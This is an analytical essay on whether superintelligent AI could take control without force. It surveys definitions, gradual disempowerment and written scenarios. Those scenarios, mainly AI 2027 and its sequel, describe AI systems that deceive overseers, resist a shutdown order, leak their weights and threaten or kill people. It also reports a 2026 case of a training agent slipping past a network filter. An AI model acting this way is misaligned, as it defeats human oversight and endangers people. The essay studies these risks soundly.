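# Could a superintelligence take control peacefully? Scenarios, arguments and evidence

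## What a peaceful takeover would be

In an AI takeover, AI systems replace humans in deciding what happens in the world, and humans cannot reverse the change. Most accounts involve force, such as an AI releasing a virus or building an army of drones. A peaceful takeover would have the same result without killing, armed force or the threat of either. AI systems might come to own most of what matters through ordinary business, or people might hand over decisions one by one until they made few themselves.

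The AI in such accounts is usually a superintelligence, meaning a system, or a group of them, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This definition doesn't specify how the system works or whether it has experiences. *AI as IA* (2025) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which are far beyond humans in one field and useless outside it. A narrower system of this sort might still make a lot of progress toward a peaceful takeover, since one that was superhuman only at investing could get very rich.

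A system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or people in general want. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024) sets out the usual explanation of why such a system would seek control, then questions parts of it. The explanation assumes that some AI systems will choose actions because they promote a goal, either because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Money, computing power and energy help with nearly any goal. A system for curing a disease and a system for beating the stock market would both do better with more of them, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. The thesis also doesn't specify how a system would gain power, and money, one of its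 standard examples of power, can be acquired lawfully in many ways.

Much of the worry about force comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else if it chose to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers a state that gains such a lead through superintelligence and turns a world of independent nations into a hierarchy with itself at the top. In that case, some humans rule the rest with the help of AI. The paper treats humanity as a whole losing control of AI as a separate risk, and only that would be an AI takeover.

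### Four tests

A takeover is peaceful if the AI takes control without killing or threatening anyone. "Peaceful" can also mean that the AI breaks no law, deceives nobody, or has the consent of the people it affects, but the definition doesn't require any of these. A peaceful takeover could be lawful and still involve deception, for example.

Suppose an AI system runs an investment fund and earns better returns than any human competitor. Through a chain of companies, it offers farmers 20% more than the market price for their land, and most accept. After thirty years it owns most of the cropland in every large grain-exporting country and decides what grows there and who may buy it. It has hurt nobody and paid its taxes. But the companies' human directors and bland names hid the real buyer, and many farmers would have refused to sell had they known who it was. The purchases could be legal and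 still deceptive. It is less clear whether people consented to the takeover, since each farmer agreed only to sell their own land, nobody agreed to the AI owning most of it, and the people who eat the grain had no say.

Whether a takeover counts as peaceful also depends on what happens afterward. If a parliament votes to take the land back and the AI responds by withholding the harvest, it is threatening people with starvation, and from then on the takeover is no longer peaceful. Property also depends on force used by others. When squatters move onto the fields, human police officers remove them, so the AI doesn't have to use force itself.

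Lawfulness is a weak test of whether a takeover has happened. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a state whose officials still sign every order, while machine-run infrastructure determines which policies they can carry out. AI systems that coordinate in this way might contribute to a coup, but their coordination is not itself a coup under the definition the paper borrows from political science. The paper also cites research finding that democracies now erode more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of military coups.

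A decisive strategic advantage also makes threats hard to identify. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a bargain in which the leader in AI promises its rivals noninterference and a share of the benefits, and they accept limits on building superintelligence themselves. Both sides would know that the leader could also shut down the rivals' programmes by force, which makes it hard to tell a trade from a threat. Consent is hard to interpret too, because an AI might produce it. Bales notes that one way to exercise power over people is to shape what they want and believe, after which they agree of their own accord.

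### Planned or unplanned, sudden or slow

Writers on AI risk often sort scenarios by whether anyone intends them and by how fast they unfold. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which takes its method from safety engineering, collects several of these distinctions from earlier work. Loss of control is active when an AI undermines its overseers and passive when people stop overseeing it. A decisive loss is quick and overt, while an accumulative one builds up until some event triggers it.

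Sudden takeovers tend to be described as intended, and gradual ones as unintended. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, contrasts a sudden loss of control, in which one very capable AI carries out its plans, with a gradual loss, in which many systems spread through society and nobody intends the result. But intention and speed can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

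| | Sudden | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **An AI plans it** | A superintelligence makes bioweapons and builds drones (a scenario that Chin analyses) | An AI buys up the world's farmland over thirty years |
| **No AI plans it** | Automated systems that nobody fully understands interact and fail together, as in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 | AI displaces workers until most people have neither income nor influence |

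The Flash Crash only partly fits its cell. On 6 May 2010, leading American stock indices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost a trillion dollars of market value. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and the high-frequency trading algorithms that reacted to it. Chin uses the episode as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because traders had spent years automating the market before it broke in minutes. Nobody planned the crash, but prices recovered, and a takeover is by definition irreversible, so the episode illustrates only the mechanism.

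The slow, unplanned case is called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces them in each. Deception hardly arises here because nobody is scheming, and most of the argument is about consent. A sudden, planned takeover could also be peaceful, although most violent scenarios are of this kind. For example, a system that already ran a country's ministries could suddenly stop taking instructions without hurting anybody.

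### What people would lose

Bales thinks the usual argument that powerful AI systems would leave humans powerless skips a step, because "power" has two meanings. Power-to is the capacity to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer gains some, and so do the patients. Power-over is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, one side's gain is the other side's loss. The instrumental convergence thesis is about power-to, so a further argument is needed to show that humans would lose out. Bales looks for one by separating three kinds of loss.

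Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who runs the players' training with their consent and for their benefit has power over them without dominating them. Bales discusses a view, which goes back to the philosopher Philip Pettit, that the mere ability to control others at will counts as domination. On this view, an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would dominate humanity even if it never used that advantage.

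Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives because they cannot get food or shelter or keep up their friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the future of civilisation. The owner of the farmland might disenfranchise whole nations while everyone ate better than before. Bales gives a larger-scale example in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation of their own. Humans could flourish in this scenario even though they had no say in nearly all of what happened.

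How much harm a system causes depends heavily on how broad and long-term its goals are. A trading system that only has to advise on a single trade within the next minute would gain little from taking more resources. If its goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, it can always use more resources and has a reason to take those that people need.

Bales also asks whether a system seeking power would use force at all. He argues that the case for domination is strongest if AI systems are strong enough to overpower humans yet weak enough to profit from human labour or fear human resistance. That range of abilities may be narrow or may not exist. Force would also have to bring greater benefits than trade, and it carries risks for the attacker. People would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and in a world with several powerful systems they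 could ally with some against others. Trade may therefore be the better strategy. It can still give one side power over the other, as critics have said of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and China's Belt and Road lending, but anyone who predicts disempowerment through trade has to explain how it would happen. These arguments are conceptual, and Bales regards the matter as unsettled and the existing arguments for the strongest assumptions as speculative.

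### Loss of control and loss of agency

Governments and their scientific advisers mostly write about "loss of control" instead of takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it in nearly the same words. It adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or that AI might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Neither definition mentions violence, so a peaceful takeover can satisfy both.

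Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreement even on whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is permanent, while the international report suggests that it may be. Stix and colleagues' own scale ranks events by severity and how hard they are to stop, with human extinction at the top. They exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the scale has no place for a world where people are healthy and prosperous but have no say in anything.

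Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most of this literature never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would be met anyway. Whoever is in control must be able to choose and revise goals. They also need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to cope with obstacles. The people and machines they rely on must be working toward roughly the same goals.

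Under this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. If people flood the courts with fake evidence that AI makes cheaply, judges lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI has replaced them. People might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. Because the definition is so broad, it cannot identify a takeover by itself. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, and they insist on asking in each case who has lost control and at what level.

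Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a much stricter standard. They define permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegation, or handing decisions to AI with little or no checking, does not meet this standard on its own, because people may still be able to change the rules or replace the system. By this standard, the AI landowner has not permanently disempowered anyone while a parliament can still tax or expropriate it and enforce the decision.

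Survival and prosperity are compatible with such a loss, and Sienicki and Sienicki build this into their accounting of risk. Let $E$ be the event that humanity goes extinct, suffers an irreversible collapse of civilisation or is permanently disempowered, and let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about. Then

$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^c),$$

where $C^c$ means that no such catastrophe occurs. A peaceful takeover that left people safe and fed would fall in the second term. An analyst who studies only disasters sets that term to zero without having argued for it. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimate of either term.

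### A dispute partly about words

Some writers do not count it as takeover when AI systems gain power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their deals. By that definition, the honest buyer of farmland can never take over, however much it owns. Bales requires AI systems to seize power actively, which can include takeover through commerce but excludes both cells of the table in which no AI has a plan. If takeover means only that AI systems decide what happens and humans cannot reverse it, it can occur in every cell. Two people could therefore agree on every event of the coming century and still disagree about whether AI had taken over peacefully. Choosing a different definition would not settle whether AI systems would become that rich, whether they would keep their bargains once nobody could enforce them, or whether people would notice in time to object.

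A peaceful takeover would also not guarantee a good result. Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad, and remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. A superintelligence that had legally bought all the world's farmland might feed everybody for centuries, or it might cover the fields with solar panels the year after the last sale.

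## Written scenarios in which people hand over control

No AI takeover has happened, so people who want to think about one in detail have to write scenarios. Some run for many pages and give a month for every event, while others are a few paragraphs of argument with an example. The most useful evidence in a scenario is its account of people's motives. If everyone has a good reason to act as they do, the outcome is at least conceivable, but a step that nobody has a reason to take weakens the scenario. In the scenarios below, people give AI systems control because they gain from it. The scenarios differ mostly in what the AI does next.

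### Handing over the keys

Duncan Sabien's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would not have to seize anything. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants humanity to stop AI development before systems become too powerful to control, but the essay gives only Sabien's views.

Sabien expects people to put AI in charge of power grids, finance and the internet "willingly and enthusiastically", and to miss any brief chance to take control back. His essay explains only how an AI would get control, leaving aside why a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival and how it might escape its developers. An AI that gained control this way could still kill people later, and Sabien's broader view of the danger assumes that it might.

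Sabien answers five common reassurances:

- People will keep AI out of crucial systems.
- They will stay in control of any AI they do let in.
- They will remove an AI that starts acting on its own in ways they don't understand.
- If they can't remove it, they will shut down large parts of the power grid or the economy.
- They will do all this in time.

Sabien responds to the hope that people will keep AI out by pointing to what they have already done. In 2016 Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to manage the cooling of its servers and cut the energy this took by 40%. Safety researchers used to argue about how tightly developers would isolate advanced systems, and assumed that nobody would connect one to the open internet. Developers later did so routinely, and let models write and run code with little supervision, because it made money. AI also makes it cheaper to replace old software,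 so a business can switch to a better model soon after one appears, and the most capable system tends to get the most work. Sabien concludes that any future system powerful enough to threaten everybody will probably already be running much of the economy.

That conclusion holds only if developers release their strongest systems. A developer might keep one to itself for months. If AI improved quickly enough in that time, those months could matter more than the years of gradual adoption before them.

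Keeping control of an AI is hard because checking its work takes time. Sabien imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. At one, a team tries to understand each recommendation before acting on it. They ask the AI to explain itself, study its code and run simulations. The other firm does whatever its AI recommends. If the AIs trade better than people, the second firm makes far more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Firms can choose to keep checking, but they lose business to those that don't.

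The result also depends on how costly the AI's mistakes are. Suppose the unchecked firm makes 1,000 trades a day at an average profit of $100, but one trade in a million loses $1 billion. The firm would suffer such a loss about once every 1,000 trading days, after earning only $100 million from its other trades. The careful firm, making 50 trades a day at $300 each, would have earned $15 million by then and would still be in business. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and until the loss, investors would see the unchecked firm earning almost seven times as much as the careful one. Competition can therefore reward delegation for years even when delegation loses money on average. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it had enough control would build up a similarly good record beforehand.

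Sabien also doubts that checking would work on a superintelligence. People would use it for problems too complicated for them, so they should expect not to understand some of its answers. The best Go players still can't explain many moves made by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system.

Some safety researchers accept the point about competition and plan around it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that refusing to defer to AIs becomes less competitive as AIs improve. It treats almost complete deference as one of the main strategies for handling the risk. Under this strategy, some of the people most worried about losing control would help hand it over. AIs would build their own successors and make the strategic decisions, provided that they were not scheming against people.

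### Could people switch it off?

Sabien calls the obvious response, turning the system off, a "fabricated option", meaning a plan that sounds possible only because it leaves out the difficult parts. He accepts that servers and power grids have switches. The difficulty is getting enough people to agree to use them.

When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover instead led a voluntary, one-minute dimming of lights. A real shutdown would do far more harm. The 2003 blackout in New York lasted 29 hours and killed as many as 90 people, and some 700 died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. Anyone who proposed a deliberate shutdown would have to persuade rival parties and rival countries that the danger was real.

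Switching AI off also does more harm as people come to depend on it. Sabien gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week before adopting AI and 200 afterward. If the hospital later removed the AI, 100 more people would die each week, even though it would only be returning to the way it used to work. There is also no obvious time to act. A shutdown looks premature while systems are weak. When stronger ones arrive, experts will disagree about whether they are dangerous, and more people will rely on them.

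Human skills may decline too. In the discussion of *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, one contributor argues that once AIs make important decisions well, people lose competence without obvious signs. People's reviews of the AI's work can sound expert long after they can no longer do the work themselves, and paying to keep them in practice looks like a waste.

The Edison story is weak evidence about emergencies, since nobody thought the country was in danger. Governments have accepted enormous losses when they believed a threat was real. In 2020 they closed schools and businesses, although the timing and length of the closures varied.

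OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a more direct test. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reported that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a broader pause the next month. On September 20 an AI agent in training was doing a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of a live connection. The agent found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested the system further. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

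These events count against a broad reading of Sabien's claim. OpenAI, a leading company, stopped twice in the middle of a race with its competitors. It also gave up something useful, although Sabien had written that going backwards is never acceptable in practice. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company decided in October to stop giving its frontier models internet access during training.

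But Sabien's main argument is about harder cases. OpenAI's managers could decide to pause without the agreement of Google, a Chinese laboratory or any government. The pauses lasted about two weeks or less. They interrupted the company's own research, and no hospital or power company had to give up a system it depended on. Even so, the technical side was imperfect. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) includes the words "kill switch failed". By November OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Sabien had written that nothing like an off switch existed for advanced AI, but this system is close to one for OpenAI's own computers.

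A better test of the shutdown objection would be a compulsory pause that covered several competitors and took away a system people used every day. Neither of OpenAI's pauses had any of these features. They show that stopping is possible while it requires little sacrifice, which Sabien doesn't deny.

### Losing control by accident

Sabien's story needs no scheming during the handover. An older scenario, *What failure looks like* (2019) by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains how people could lose control while everything seemed to be going well. Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. In his example, people can learn by trial and error which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning would therefore make people much better at persuading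 Bob without making them much better at helping him decide.

The same thing happens throughout society in Christiano's scenario. Companies use AI to raise profits, police forces use it to reduce complaints, and legislators use it to look as if they are solving problems. Each benefits, at least on paper. At first people notice the side effects and improve the measures. Later the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, so they automate the corrections too, and again judge the results by something easy to measure. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. For a while people do get richer, so informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. This part of the essay anticipates later work on gradual disempowerment. No army is involved, although the companies end up manipulating their customers, and even extorting and stealing from people.

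Christiano's essay also describes AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce some by chance, and they would do well on tests because that is a good way to gain influence. At first they would make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. They would stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano expected a lot of destruction at that point, but he also allowed for "bloodless revolutions". Military leaders might give an order, find that their automated forces ignored it, and discover that any response depended on the same machines.

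In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that language like this hides the role of force. A Vox article had taken the essay to describe a future without robot armies, but Shulman thought AI would end up controlling all the armies that mattered and could take whatever it wanted from people. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would come soon after people lost the ability to steer society, perhaps about a year later. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last chance to prevent the outcome. Shulman doubted that the earlier period would last. If people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to repair the damage, and if they didn't, they would soon lose nearly everything. On either view, a peaceful takeover of this kind might only briefly precede a violent one.

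The transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describing a nonviolent AI takeover. Altman told the bankers that he worried about enemies misusing superintelligence and about AI that refuses to let people turn it off. A third danger, which he found harder to imagine but "quite scary," was that models might "accidentally take over the world" because people relied on them without understanding them.

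Altman's example was chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone by choosing among the moves it suggested. Then the machines improved until the person only made the team worse. Altman put this period at two or three months, but it was much longer, since teams of people and computers were still beating lone computers at a tournament in 2005. He imagined a US president who could not do better than follow the advice of a future model, "ChatGPT-7", but could not understand that advice. Altman might hand over OpenAI to the model for the same reason. Each decision to follow the advice could be correct, but together they would transfer much of society's decision-making to a system that nobody fully understood.

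Altman described a different mechanism in a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). He said that if the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, the model might gradually persuade everyone of something without intending to. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people quite hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

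Altman sells the product that he predicts will outperform presidents, so his prediction isn't neutral. His statements about his own plans are better evidence, because he is one of the people who would hand over control. He told Cowen that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. But he also said that people trust other people more than AI, even when they shouldn't, and that society might take much longer to get comfortable with the idea. At the Federal Reserve he admitted that he shares this reluctance. He thinks ChatGPT diagnoses illness better than most doctors, but he still wouldn't trust it with his health unless a human doctor was involved. If many people feel the same way, the handover will be slower and less enthusiastic than Sabien expects.

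### When killing follows a lawful rise

*AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has two endings. In the worse one, AI systems gain control mostly through legal means and then kill nearly everyone.

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. Agent-5 gives politicians and officials the best advice they have ever had. It could attempt a coup, but people might still manage to unplug it, so it mostly follows the rules and gains influence by lobbying and trading favours. AI 2027 doesn't assume that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything, and holds that the story would work even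 if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 is managing the economy so well by 2028 that people who lose their jobs are happy to be replaced. It also tells the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while China's leading AI tells Beijing the same about the US. Both governments put AI into their armed forces and set up special zones where it directs the construction of robot factories. Investors pay for the factories because the returns are enormous. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace treaty and replace both AIs with a joint successor, which the AIs have secretly designed to serve their own goals. In 2030 the robot economy runs out of room, and the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans are in the way.

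*AI 2027* places the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027. The takeover is therefore complete about two and a half years before the mass killing. Until the killing, most people are prosperous and increasingly confident. The AI deceives people throughout, and their consent depends on false beliefs. It uses force last because an attack in 2027 might have failed, while by 2030 an attack carries almost no risk.

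*My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes the part of the scenario in which AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. It objects that only one side in the scenario has AI superpowers, and argues that extinction is far from certain once the defenders have them too. If so, an attack would stay risky for longer, which would give the AI a reason to keep the peace during that time.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of the assumptions. OpenBrain now has close American competitors, and Agent-4 resists when the president orders its shutdown. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and forms an alliance with China's leading AI. Then it leaks its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computers can run it.

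Agent-4 writes to the leaders of several dozen countries and offers technology that would let them keep up with the United States. It promises that they can watch everything it does and switch it off at any time. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, start using it for low-stakes tasks. Meanwhile it secretly helps hackers and terrorists, which makes governments more eager for its help against these attackers. As international tension rises, many of these countries let it choose targets for their drones and missiles. They know the Americans consider it misaligned, but they are more afraid of depending on the United States.

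The use of force begins much earlier in this story. Iran attacks an American company's data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps advancing its AI. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they offer a deal to the leading American AI, which is loyal to people, and threaten to use conventional and biological weapons if it refuses. Under the deal, the Chinese AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the American AI manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Humanity flourishes but permanently loses three-quarters of space. Because of the threats, this isn't a peaceful takeover, and it may not be a takeover at all, since people keep Earth and a loyal AI.

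| Scenario | Why people hand over control | Does an AI plan it? | Where force enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabien | Unchecked AI earns more, and removing it costs lives | It doesn't need to | Possibly after the handover, which is where the essay stops |
| Christiano | AI improves whatever people measure | Not at first, but influence-seeking systems may emerge | In a breakdown, or perhaps a year after people lose control |
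| Altman | The AI gives better advice than people can | No | It doesn't |
| *AI 2027* | Good advice, economic growth and fear of China | Yes | About two and a half years after people lose control |
| AI Futures Project | Weaker countries fear American dominance | Yes | Before the final deal |

### How much a story can show

The authors of *AI 2027* wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for any particular ending. This makes each step plausible, but the whole story can still be very unlikely. Suppose a story has ten turning points with two possible outcomes each, and the author always chooses the one with a 60% chance. The probability of the complete story is

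$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. It is still the likeliest of the 1,024 possible stories. Extra detail makes a scenario easier to picture and less likely to come true, and readers often notice only the first effect. Christiano wrote in his own essay that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

The ending could still be likely, because many of the other 1,023 stories might end the same way. The probability of a peaceful takeover is the sum of the probabilities of every path that leads to one, and none of these scenarios includes that calculation. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the writer Wei Dai argued that AI could go wrong in so many ways that no single story is likely to cover most of the risk. He also worried that readers would remember a vivid story as the main thing to fear.

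Authors also sometimes choose turning points for convenience. The author of the 2026 scenario says in his notes that the deal between the AIs could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war. He had it hold largely because that was easier to model. He also tried two other kinds of ending, ran into problems with both, and arrived at one much like the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, helped him choose the events, so the agreement between the two scenarios is not independent evidence. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises.

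Sabien's argument is less exposed to this problem because it has few steps and no dates. It relies on two general tendencies: competition rewards people who don't check their AI, and the losses from removing AI keep growing. The lack of detail also makes the argument harder to prove wrong, since it doesn't predict that people will hand over control by any given year. Some events would still count against it, for example if a large country took AI out of its hospitals or its army after years of relying on it, and accepted the losses.

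## The argument that human influence could drain away without a plan

Sabien and Christiano both allow for AI systems with aims of their own. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. CBS News covered the idea in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that institutions serve people partly because of elections and consumer choice, but perhaps more because institutions need people. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to defend it, companies need staff and customers, and ideas need human minds to spread. A government that let its citizens starve would soon have no revenue and no army. If AI did the work and the fighting, the same government could neglect its citizens and lose little.

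Kulveit and colleagues describe an institution as "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep institutions this way on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions run on human work and thought.
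3. As institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If enough of this happens together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

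Most of the argument depends on the second step, which is hard to test because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people. The closest case that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the "rentier state", whose government lives on oil or similar income and needs little tax. Such governments can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they tend to answer less to everyone else. But they still need human police and soldiers, so they are only a partial test of the idea. The tendency also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

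Retired people are another possible counterexample. They do little paid work and no fighting, yet democracies spend a great deal on them. Their votes may protect them, which would suggest that people don't need to be economically useful to be protected. Or they may be safe only because today's workers, who have bargaining power, expect to retire one day, in which case an economy without workers would remove that protection.

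### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People earn money by making things for each other, and their spending determines what gets made. A café sells coffee because its customers have wages to spend, and the farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they want wages too.

Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI, as in Sabien's example of the two investment firms. Kulveit and colleagues add less obvious pressures. Training a human specialist takes years, while copying an AI takes only computing power. Human workers come with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and few similar requirements apply to AI. People also respond to automation before it happens. A student who expects AI to take over translation won't study it, and employers won't pay to train translators,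 so there will be fewer good human translators and the switch to AI will come sooner.

In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Suppose people start with all the income in the economy, and over thirty years their income triples while the economy grows a hundredfold. They end up three times as rich, but with only 3% of the income. Most economic activity could then go toward building computers and running calculations that no person understands or wants. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody's life gets worse, because people could no longer direct those resources to their own ends.

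Absolute disempowerment means that people can't meet their basic needs. This could happen if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If data centres can pay ten times as much as farmers for land and electricity, food becomes more expensive, even if AI has made films and games almost free. Supply chains for human goods might also shut down as supplying machines became more profitable.

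The weakest step in this argument is from lost wages to lost control. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if machines do all the work, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people. He sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own property, because an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep the profits. If AIs did earn wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50%. Davidson does expect very few people to end up with the wealth.

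Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control over it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king, who once had a lot of say over taxes and could spend the revenue, now has almost no say over either. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. People who lose their savings now can go back to work, but they couldn't in a fully automated economy. Another reply was that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

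The investment rules explain why some people might get much richer than others, but not why AI systems would get richer than people, since the same rules would keep most AIs out. The tax office is a better example because it shows a legal title can outlast the power that once went with it. But the king lost that power to other people, who wanted it. Davidson's objection therefore stands unless AI systems come to own property or make bad decisions on their owners' behalf. Economic models of ownership address how likely that is.

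### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and habits that compete to spread. A good recipe spreads because it feeds people. A harmful belief can also spread, by exploiting fear or loneliness, but the damage has always been limited because beliefs needed living people to pass them on. A sect that told its members to stop eating would soon die out. If AI systems wrote, repeated and read most of what circulated, an idea could keep spreading even if it killed the people who believed it.

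People have good reasons to let AI into culture. It offers patience and affection to those who get little from others, and it cheaply makes songs and stories to suit one person's taste. Once friends and colleagues use it, avoiding it becomes lonely. AI can also test many versions of a message quickly. Society took years to learn to distrust spam and to worry about social media, and it may not have that long to adjust to much better propaganda.

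One early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, would slip into a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney as a bit of culture that spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it. They report that the harm was small and that companies now usually train their products to avoid this personality.

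Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. Human culture might likewise flourish without affecting the world's direction. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems would use people as instruments in ideological struggles that those people couldn't follow, and culture might suppress people's ability to think for themselves.

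Davidson replies that people with money will still decide which culture sells. He argues that those who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit objects that culture largely determines what people want to buy in the first place. His example is that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, many with almost no money, influence what some very rich Americans believe about politics.

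A commenter on the same essay offered a more hopeful argument. Even if groups favouring human control paid for only 1% of AI-written content and their opponents paid for 99%, the 1% might be about as engaging as the rest, because there is a limit to how entertained a person can be. People would then choose whichever message they preferred. This seems plausible for entertainment but is less reassuring for news and advice, where people often take whatever their usual AI gives them.

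### The state and its use of force

Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, run the courts and offices, and serve as police and soldiers. AI could make governments less dependent on them for all three. If most tax came from AI companies, a government would lose much of its financial reason to educate people or keep them healthy. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, the laws might become so complicated that citizens needed AI to understand their own rights.

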